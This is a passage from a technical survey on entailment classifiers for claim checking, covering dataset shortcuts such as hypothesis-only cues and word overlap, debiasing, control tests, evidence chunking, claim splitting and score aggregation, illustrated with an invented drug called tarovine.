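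DocNLI combines ANLI with question-answering data and three collections of news summaries. The human-written summaries serve as examples of entailment by their articles. Yin and colleagues made false summaries by replacing eight words with a language model's guesses, swapping five names or numbers, or replacing a sentence with a generated one. They checked 200 of the altered summaries by hand and found that none was true of its article. The dataset merges neutral and contradiction into one label, but training on it helps with longer evidence. A classifier trained on DocNLI answered 85.8% of questions about short stories correctly without any training on that task, compared with 70.7% for one trained on MultiNLI and 25% for guessing.

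Input length limits all these classifiers. The average SNLI premise has 14 tokens and the average hypothesis has 8, but the news articles in DocNLI's largest source average 766 words. Standard encoders of the BERT generation accept at most 512 tokens for both texts together. Software usually cuts off the excess without a warning, so a classifier may return "neutral" because the supporting sentence was cut. Yin and colleagues also tried Longformer, an encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. It scored an F1 of 44.4, against 61.2 for the 512-token RoBERTa, although they used the smaller version of Longformer and lacked the computing power to tune it properly. The more common solution is to select short passages first, which the next section covers.

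### Labels that the claim gives away

In 2018, two groups tested whether classifiers needed the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier based on words and word pairs to predict the NLI label from the hypothesis alone. They split each test set into an "easy" part, which this classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, used both the premise and the hypothesis.

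| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres as training | MultiNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| DIIN, all pairs | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DIIN, easy pairs | 93.4 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| DIIN, hard pairs | 72.7 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowdworkers had to invent a false caption quickly, and it was easy to add "nobody" or "no", or to write that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote captions that might be true by adding a reason or an adjective, and true ones by replacing specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Both words appear in the example of a true caption in SNLI's instructions, which probably gave workers the idea. Length was also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens,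 while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

These results show that the test scores were inflated, but they don't show that DIIN failed to use the premise. DIIN scored 72.7% on SNLI's hard pairs, where a classifier that used only the same hypothesis cues would score 0% by construction. DIIN scored about 20 points higher on the easy pairs, which suggests that it used cues as well as comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

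In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only network beat always guessing the most common label on six. The relative gain was largest on SNLI, where the network scored 69.0% against 34.3%, and was also large on MultiNLI. The network could also do well on data without human-written hypotheses. On one dataset that a program had generated from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6% for models that used both texts.

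*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' hypotheses contain similar clues to the label. This matters for the checkers described later that learn from generated examples.

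Fact-checking data has the same problem. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, where always giving one label would score 33.3%. To find the cues, they ranked word pairs w for each label l by

p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l)).

This score is high for phrases that are both frequent and strongly linked to the label. The top phrase for "refuted" was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences in the training claims were in refuted ones. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" also ranked near the top. Negation was the simplest way for FEVER's annotators to make a true statement false.

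A claim-only classifier could also succeed through knowledge of the world, since BERT's pretraining data includes Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues checked this with a smaller network that had no such pretraining. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random word vectors, which carry no knowledge, so most of the advantage over 33.3% came from patterns in the claims.

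They then built a test set on which these patterns are useless. Its construction starts from one FEVER pair:

- The original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the original evidence describes Roth as an English actor and director.
- A person writes a second pair with the same label and the opposite fact. In this case, the claim is that Tim Roth is an American actor, and the evidence describes an American actor and director.
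- Combining each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, both refuted.

Every claim now appears in one supported pair and one refuted pair, and so does every piece of evidence. A classifier that uses only the claim must score exactly 50%. The full symmetric set has 956 pairs, made from 239 original pairs.

| Model trained on FEVER | Ordinary FEVER pairs | Symmetric test |
|---|---|---|
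| NSMN, a leading FEVER system | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM, an earlier neural network | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain this drop, because two people who relabelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. However, the new evidence is often false, and a model pretrained on Wikipedia may rely on what it learned there instead. That is still an error in claim checking, because the verdict should depend on the supplied text and change when the text does. Schuster and colleagues give the realistic example of the claim that Simona Halep had failed to win a Wimbledon title, which was correct until she won in July 2019.

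### Word overlap

Cues can also lie in the relation between the two texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether trained classifiers had learned an overlap rule much like the hand-written ones. They described three versions of it:

| Shortcut | Assumption | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
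| Subsequence | It entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | It entails any complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. The shortcuts give the right answer only for the half of the pairs that are entailments. They trained four models on MultiNLI and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed".

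BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it got 95–99% of the entailments right. On the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The three older models did no better on most of these cases. Crowdworkers also made errors on HANS, but about as often on entailments (75% correct) as on non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

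Much of this comes from the training data. Among MultiNLI's training pairs, 2,158 support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a classifier can label those pairs correctly by using a second shortcut based on negation.

Word overlap matters more in claim checking than in most NLI tests, because a language model that answers from a document tends to reuse the document's words. For example, a report might contain the sentence "If larger trials confirm the result, tarovine could replace older drugs", and the model might write "Larger trials confirm the result". Every word of the claim is in the evidence, so a classifier with the constituent shortcut would accept it.

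### The neutral label on short phrases

More recent work shows that a classifier can also fail when its inputs are shorter than the ones it was built for. Feng and Bikakis study a system that splits both sentences into short phrases such as "dog runs" and "dog moves". A joint encoder, called a linker, predicts how phrases from the premise relate to phrases from the hypothesis, and a logic program then derives the label for the whole sentence. The linker had no labelled phrase pairs to learn from, so training favoured the links that led to the correct sentence label.

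The linker's test set contained 3,600 phrase pairs, split equally among entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 proposed the labels, and an author reviewed all of them. On the pairs from SNLI and the two parts of MultiNLI, the linker recognised 96.7–98.7% of the entailments but only 29.3–45.3% of the neutral pairs. A separate linker for SICK, a dataset of simpler sentences, recognised 92.6% of the entailments and 4.8% of the contradictions. In one SICK example, it linked "man speak" to "man is silent" as an entailment.

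These figures do not apply to ordinary entailment classifiers, since the same small encoder recognised 78–79% of neutral pairs on SNLI and MultiNLI when trained on whole sentences. One likely reason for the linker's bias is that a sentence label gives little information about each phrase. If a hypothesis has five parts and the premise leaves one open, the sentence is neutral even if the linker wrongly accepts the other four.

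The sentence classifier also performed poorly on phrases. When Feng and Bikakis put it into the same system without further training, accuracy on SNLI fell from 85.2% to 51.1%, and the system correctly labelled only 9.4% of the neutral sentence pairs. The trained linker also scored below the sentence classifier, at 78.2%, so the conversion into phrases causes some of this loss. Still, anyone who splits claims into short parts before scoring them should test the classifier on those parts and report results for the neutral label separately.

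General language models may have a similar weakness. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) gave such models extra information about how words in the premise and hypothesis relate, for example that a dog is an animal and is not a cat. Accuracy rose by more than 10% for some models, and the gain was greatest on non-entailment pairs.

### What debiasing and adversarial data achieved

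Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by changing how classifiers are trained. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training examples that go against a cue, such as supported claims containing "did not". After reweighting, refuted claims carried 35% of the total weight among claims containing "did not", down from 83%.

Another method, product of experts, uses a second model that is deliberately limited to the shortcut, such as a claim-only classifier. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to sum to 1, and computes the loss on the result. Suppose a claim contains "not" and the claim-only model gives "refuted" 90% and "supported" 10%, while the main model gives each 50%. The combined probabilities are 90% and 10%. If the correct label is "refuted", the loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone, so the main model learns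 little from this example. If the correct label is "supported", the loss is 2.30 and the main model has to change a lot. Developers discard the claim-only model after training.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that this method raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric FEVER test by 9.8 points. The method requires the developer to know what the shortcut is. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this requirement by using a very small network as the second model, on the assumption that a weak model will mostly learn shortcuts.

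| Method, applied to BERT | Ordinary FEVER pairs, before and after | Symmetric test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Product of experts, claim-only model | 86.0% → 84.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Product of experts, very small model | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |

Each method lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pairs, where the cues help. The best result on the symmetric test closes less than a quarter of the gap between standard training and a perfect score. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) describes another approach, which trains the encoder so that a classifier given only the encoded hypothesis cannot predict the label.

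An ordinary test set can't show whether such methods work. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing the method lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 points. SNLI's test pairs contain the same cues as its training pairs, so this small difference reveals little about how much the model relied on them. The cues were still easy to learn eight years after their discovery. The hypothesis-only model in the same paper associated "not", "nobody" and "never" with contradiction at an average confidence of 0.84.

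Changing the data can be more effective, at least for the problem that the new data targets. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored about 100% on HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. But when they left some templates out of training, it sometimes failed on those templates. It scored 0% on passive sentences that were entailments, probably because none of the passives in its training data were entailments. The added pairs also improved accuracy on non-entailments in another researcher's set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, but accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

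Yin and colleagues balanced DocNLI in a way that resembles the symmetric test. At first, a hypothesis-only classifier could recognise the altered summaries by their style, so Yin and colleagues added altered summaries that followed from their premise and human-written ones that did not. In the final dataset, the hypothesis-only classifier had an F1 of 22.0, close to the 19.9 for random guessing.

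ANLI's adversarial writers made the task harder but did not fully remove the cues. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the three rounds. Guessing would score 33%.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Both texts | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI | Both texts | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
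| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

In the second and third rounds, the premise added less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test, since a model trained only on ANLI reached about 86% on MultiNLI, so it must have learned to compare texts. RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage because the writers in those rounds had written their examples specifically to fool it.

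Training on ANLI reduced some kinds of error but not others. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa trained with and without ANLI on existing stress tests. Accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, which is useful for checking claims with figures. Accuracy stayed at about 62% on a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each hypothesis, and at about 67% on one that adds irrelevant words to reduce the hypothesis's overlap with the premise.

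### Control tests

Since no training method removes all shortcuts, anyone who uses an entailment classifier as a baseline should check how much its verdicts depend on the evidence. Four changes to the tarovine example show how to test this.

| Test | Change | Correct result | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | Replace the report with one on knee surgery | All four claims become neutral | The verdicts stay the same |
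| Swap the evidence | Exchange the figures, so that pressure fell by 3 mmHg with tarovine and 12 mmHg with placebo | The supported claim becomes a contradiction and the contradicted claim an entailment | Either verdict stays the same |
| Negate the claim | Insert "did not" or "does not" | Entailment and contradiction change places, and the stroke claim stays neutral | Negated claims are all contradictions |
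| Exchange the roles | "Placebo lowered systolic blood pressure more than tarovine did" | Contradiction | Entailment, because the words match |

Removing the evidence can test either the classifier or the dataset. The first test runs the finished classifier with unrelated evidence, as in the table. If its verdicts stay the same, it is using cues in the claim or facts from its pretraining. An empty premise is less reliable because the classifier wasn't trained on one and may respond unpredictably. The second test trains a new classifier on the claims alone. This measures how much of the dataset can be solved without evidence and gives a baseline for every other score. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. On two other fact-checking datasets, the claim-only version scored higher than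 the version with both texts, so a good score on those datasets doesn't show that a checker can use evidence.

The swap test is the most direct, because only the evidence changes. It should count a claim as correct only if both verdicts are right. A classifier that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict twice and scores 0%, though its ordinary accuracy would be 50%. Editing the evidence takes human effort, but ready-made data exists. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes VitaminC, a dataset based on how Wikipedia pages change over time. It pairs a claim with two very similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting it and the other contradicting it.

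Negating a claim is an informative test when the original claim is contradicted or neutral. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will pass when the supported claim is negated, because the correct verdict is then contradiction. It will fail on "tarovine did not lower systolic blood pressure less than placebo did", which the report establishes, and on "tarovine does not reduce the risk of stroke", about which the report contains nothing.

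## Splitting claims and selecting evidence passages

Most entailment classifiers were trained on pairs of short texts, often single sentences, but claim checkers rarely receive such pairs. The evidence may be a whole article, and one generated sentence often makes several assertions, only some of which the evidence supports. A developer can divide the evidence into passages, split the claim into parts, or both.

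### Whole documents, sentences and chunks

The simplest approach uses the whole document as the premise. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example of how this fails. A classifier gave a 91% probability that a news article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. Scoring every article sentence against every summary sentence gave these entailment probabilities:

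| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first two summary sentences each have a strong match, but the third has none above 0.04.

Laban and colleagues then varied the size of the pieces on six datasets of summaries that people had labelled for consistency. They compared a classifier trained on MultiNLI with one also trained on VitaminC, the dataset of contrasting Wikipedia evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy with a rule that takes the highest evidence score for each summary sentence and averages those scores.

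| Evidence passage | Claim | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole document | One sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| One paragraph | One sentence | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | One sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| One sentence | Whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts into sentences raised the first classifier's accuracy by about 14 points but made no difference to the second. Much of the apparent benefit of small passages therefore came from making up for the first classifier's training data. Both classifiers did badly when the evidence was a single sentence and the claim was a whole summary, because one sentence rarely supports everything in a summary.

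Splitting documents into small passages also makes scoring slower. On the same graphics processor, a classifier that read whole documents processed about 6,200 documents a minute, while the sentence-by-sentence method processed 435. The documents averaged 33 sentences.

Many checkers use chunks of intermediate size. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, for a total of at most 31. A DeBERTa-v3 classifier scores each claim against all of them. The method selects the best supporting chunk and the best contradicting chunk separately, so it can catch a contradiction even when another chunk supports the claim.

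Fixing the number of chunks limits computation, but the chunks grow with the document. A sixteenth of a 750-word article is about 47 words, while a sixteenth of a 16,000-word report is 1,000 words, more than many encoders accept. Chunk boundaries can also separate neighboring sentences. With equal-length chunks, every division into two or more has a boundary at the document's midpoint, so the sentences on either side of it appear together only in the whole-document chunk.

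Overlapping chunks keep neighbouring sentences together. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker that first compares each claim with overlapping chunks, then checks it again against the full text. The checker uses the first result only as a hint about where to look.

A checker can also retrieve a few promising passages and ignore the rest. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) recommends this when the premise is too long for the classifier. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, adapted its method as follows:

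1. The classifier scores every sentence against the claim.
2. The program takes the two sentences with the highest entailment scores and the two with the highest contradiction scores.
3. It joins them into two short texts, one with the supporting sentences first and the other with the contradicting sentences first.
4. The classifier scores both texts against the claim, and the program averages the results to decide between support and contradiction.

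Searching for both supporting and refuting sentences matters because a search for support alone could miss a sentence that refutes the claim. However, any method that discards passages can discard one the classifier needs. The classifier may then correctly label the remaining passages "neutral" even though the full document supports or refutes the claim.

### When the evidence is spread over several sentences

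Alt and colleagues give the example of the claim that Margaret Thatcher was the most senior politician in Britain's Conservative Party in 1975. One evidence sentence states that the party's leader is its most senior politician, and another states that Thatcher won the party's leadership election that year. Together they support the claim, but neither does alone.

Even a perfect entailment classifier would label both sentences neutral if it scored them separately, and it would give the same label to a sentence about Thatcher's childhood. Pairwise scoring has no direct way to combine evidence across sentences, because it scores each one without considering the others.

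Alt and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. Each method had to rank the candidate sentences so that a reader going down the list would find enough evidence as early as possible. The score for a claim is 1 / (1 + the number of unnecessary sentences read), so one unnecessary sentence gives 0.5. The table groups the average scores by the smallest number of sentences that could settle the claim.

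| Ranking method | One sentence | Two sentences | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

For a single claim, a score of 0.12 would mean reading roughly seven unnecessary sentences. Embedding similarity did better because a sentence that supplies only part of the proof is still on the right topic. GPT-4o chose each sentence after seeing the ones it had already chosen, so it could look for the missing part of the proof.

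They also tried this step-by-step approach with the entailment classifier, joining each candidate to the sentences already selected. The overall score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. They attribute the drop to the classifier's training on single-sentence premises. Joint encoders can process several sentences together, so a classifier trained on longer premises might do better, but they did not test one.

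Choosing too little evidence also affects human readers. In a test with five participants, people reached the right verdict on 94% of claims when they could reveal ranked sentences one by one, and on 74% when they saw a fixed selection. They could not decide in 23% of cases with the fixed selection, compared with 5% with the ranked list.

### Splitting a claim into parts

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised splitting generated text into atomic facts, which they define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people. A language model proposed the splits, one group of annotators corrected them, and another group checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on such a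 sentence can't show which part is wrong.

The FActScore of a response y is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports:

f(y) = (number of supported facts in y) / (number of facts in y).

A system's score is the average over the responses in which it did not decline to answer. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that every fact is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption often fails outside biographies. An answer about tarovine with nine correct background facts and one invented dose would still score 90%. The measure also ignores omissions, so a system can raise its score by writing less.

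It is not clear how finely to split a claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This divides naturally into one claim for each state, but a program could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Each of these trivial facts would raise a score based on the share of supported facts.

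Each part must also make sense without the surrounding text. Replacing "he" with a name is often enough, but not always. In one of their examples, a sentence says that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself but omits electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct.

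Metropolitansky and Larson test whether missing context changes the verdict on a claim. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for both versions and compare the verdicts. They also test whether each extracted claim follows from the source and whether the claims cover everything in it that can be checked.

The claim extraction method Claimify uses a language model in three stages. It first removes unverifiable content, such as opinions. It then resolves ambiguous wording, or leaves the sentence out if the context does not make the meaning clear. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims and adds missing context in brackets.

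In a test on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the source text entailed 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted, compared with 89.1%, 96.6% and 99.2% for three other methods. Missing context was a more common problem. For 19–22% of the claims from each method, adding the context changed the verdict or meant that the original evidence no longer supported the claim.

An entailment classifier did poorly at checking the extracted claims. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves, and the classifier's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another. A prompted language model's labels differed on five.

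Splitters can also change what a claim means. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 splits that found problems in eleven, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. Oukelmoun and colleagues tell their splitter to copy the original wording, because a language model that paraphrases a false claim may silently correct it.

### Question-answer units

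Even an atomic fact can combine a correct detail with an incorrect one. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) discusses a summary of a news article about a man who had measles when he died. The summary gives measles as the cause of death, but according to the article the cause was still unknown. A FActScore-style split includes "The man died of measles", which is unsupported as a whole even though the man did die.

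Their method, QASemConsistency, breaks the text into question-answer pairs. Each pair links one action or event to one detail about it:

| Question | Answer | Supported by the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Who died? | A man | Yes |
| How did someone die? | From measles | No |
| What failed to do something? | A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| What did it fail to do? | Establish how he got the illness | No |

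The last answer is wrong because the examination did not establish the cause of death. Under the method, 7 of the 12 pairs listed for the summary are supported, while under the FActScore-style split only one of five claims is supported. In the full dataset of more than 3,000 examples, 27% of the actions and events had both supported and unsupported details.

These question-answer pairs locate an error more precisely, but do not always show what it is. The pair "What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man" is unsupported because the inquest had not opened yet, but neither the question nor the answer shows that the tense is wrong. The pairs are also very short, and Feng and Bikakis found that a classifier trained on sentences was unreliable on short phrases.

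### How a condition or causal link disappears

Suppose a language model reads the tarovine report and writes, "Headaches were equally common in both groups because tarovine lowered blood pressure." A splitter that extracts only simple facts would produce the first two parts in this table.

| Part | What the report does to it |
|---|---|
| Headaches were equally common in both groups. | Establishes it |
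| Tarovine lowered blood pressure. | Establishes it |
| The fall in blood pressure is the reason headaches were equally common. | Contains nothing about it |

Both facts pass, so the checker accepts a claim whose explanation has no support. Only the third part tests the link that "because" asserts.

Losing a condition can instead make the checker reject a claim that it should accept. The report supports the claim "Tarovine lowers systolic blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure if they also have type 2 diabetes". If the splitter puts the condition in a separate part, the other part is the broad claim, which the report does not establish, so the checker rejects the original claim.

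Under the strict definition of entailment, a claim that only joins two statements with "and" can be safely split, because the evidence entails the claim exactly when it entails both statements. The word "because" adds another assertion, and "if" changes what the claim asserts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no work with a criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim into atomic parts preserves its truth.

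One remedy is to have the splitter also output the connections between a claim's parts. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a splitter that returns the parts together with a logical formula and a list of causal links. If the splitter can't produce a valid split, the system checks the whole claim.

Another is to split less. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, had annotators regroup 5,755 atomic claims from medical answers into 2,524 larger units. The annotators merged claims in three situations:

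- The claims listed features, causes or factors that made sense only as a set.
- They formed a causal or conditional chain.
- One was a conclusion and the others were the findings that justified it.

They kept standalone facts and changes of topic separate. They also separated a false fact from the true ones around it so that it would not be overlooked. Of the resulting units, 1,554 combined several atomic claims.

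Language models then checked both versions. Across three medical datasets, the larger units matched or improved the F1 score for false claims. Among the merged units, the gain was largest for causal and conditional chains. Checking the larger units took 24–73% fewer model calls, although a splitter that uses a lot of compute could cancel out the saving.

### When splitting helps and when it harms

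Splitting helps most when a claim joins assertions that can be checked separately and one of them is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part claim with an error in its decisive part. Support for the other two parts hid the error, and scoring each part separately gave the correct verdict. The problem remains when splitting is incomplete. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted claims with several parts on partial evidence.

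Each part also needs suitable evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the evidence for each part. A language model's verdicts improved significantly when each part came with its own marked evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every part did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse.

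The improvement is probably an upper limit, because people selected the evidence and the main test also used the correct label for each part. When a model produced the labels, wrong "true" or "false" labels did more damage than "unverified" ones.

How a system splits a claim can matter more than whether it splits it. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had language models divide claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, then find evidence for each slot. Splitting claims this way removes the context that connects the details. For the claim "Tarovine lowered systolic blood pressure by 12 mmHg", a report that another drug lowered it by 12 mmHg could be used as evidence for the amount.

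Their fix, SIFT, keeps the extracted passages but checks them again against the full claim and changes the verdict if the two disagree. The table shows accuracy for two of the language models they tested.

| Model and dataset | Whole claim | Fixed slots | Fixed slots with SIFT | Atomic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, FEVER | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, FEVER | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
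| Gemma2-9B, SciFact | 76.1% | 68.6% | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, SciFact | 69.7% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 72.3% |

The largest loss from fixed slots was 27.6 points, for Gemma2-9B on FEVER, and re-scoring recovered 17.6 of those points. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the slots reduced accuracy, re-scoring recovered 53.2% of the loss. Most of the loss came from the rigid slots. Splitting claims into atomic facts beat checking the whole claim in four of eight comparisons, with an average gain of 0.3 points.

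Dey and Collomosse kept the slots because a correct verdict can rest on evidence that does not support the claim, and slots make it easier to inspect which evidence covers which detail. They used an entailment classifier to measure how often the cited evidence entailed the claim when a system answered "supports". For Gemma2-9B on FEVER, it did so in 49.7% of cases when the model checked the whole claim and 59.3% with SIFT. These figures are probably too low, because the classifier recognised only 79% of the sound evidence in a test against human labels.

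When a claim is split into slots, separate documents can also support its details without describing the same event. To catch these cases, Dey and Collomosse added a final rule that can overturn SIFT's verdict, using a DeBERTa classifier's scores for the full claim against three-sentence windows. They also tested that classifier alone, which provides a trained-model baseline for the whole system.

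| Accuracy | FEVER | SciFact | 5PILS | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa alone, claim not split | 91.7% | 69.7% | 63.9% | 53.6% |
| Full system, range over four language models | 78.2–94.7% | 70.2–84.0% | 72.8–77.4% | 56.5–66.8% |

On FEVER, the classifier alone beat the full system with three of the four language models. FEVER suits the classifier because most claims need only one sentence of evidence and the dataset resembles the classifier's training data. On the other datasets, the full system did better with every language model. These include 5PILS and DP, where the evidence comes from several retrieved documents.

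For short claims, splitting often adds cost without a clear benefit. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into two to four atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, but made checking two to four times as expensive. It recommends against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy. On numerical claims, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the language model.

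A fixed splitting rule also treats simple and dense claims alike. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes adapting the amount of splitting to each claim. A developer can test any splitting rule by running the same classifier on the same evidence with the claims left whole and comparing the results.

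## Combining scores into one verdict

A claim split into three parts and checked against five evidence passages gives 15 pairs, and an entailment classifier returns three probabilities for each pair. An aggregation rule turns these numbers into one verdict, usually by combining the scores across passages for each part of the claim and then combining the results across parts. Two checkers with the same classifier can give opposite verdicts if their aggregation rules differ.

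### Combining passages

Suppose a search finds five passages for the supported claim "In the trial, tarovine lowered systolic blood pressure more than placebo did". The search gives each passage a relevance score r between 0 and 1. The classifier then gives each passage a probability e that it entails the claim and a probability c that it contradicts the claim. The remaining probability is that the passage is neutral. The numbers are made up.

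| Passage | r | e | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the trial | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Blood pressure results | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Headache results | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Recruitment of patients | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Funding statement | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Four common rules compute a support score E from these numbers. Swapping e and c in each formula gives the contradiction score C. The larger score determines the verdict if it reaches a threshold, here 0.5 for the first three rules and 0.52 for the last. Otherwise the verdict is "not established". In the final column, a published correction reporting that placebo worked better (r = 0.9, e = 0.01, c = 0.95) replaces the funding statement.

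| Rule | Support score E | Original five passages | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top passage | e of the passage with the highest r | E = 0.03, C = 0.02: not established | E = 0.03, C = 0.02: not established |
| Maximum | max eᵢ | E = 0.94, C = 0.02: supported | E = 0.94, C = 0.95: contradicted |
| Mean | Σ eᵢ / n | E = 0.20, C = 0.01: not established | E = 0.20, C = 0.20: not established |
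| Relevance-weighted sum | Σ rᵢeᵢ / (Σ rᵢeᵢ + Σ rᵢcᵢ) | E = 0.96, C = 0.04: supported | E = 0.50, C = 0.50: not established |

The top-passage rule works only if the search ranks the decisive passage first, which is difficult. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tuned a search on SciFact abstracts. The tuned search ranked a correct evidence sentence first for 56% of claims and in the top five for 94%.

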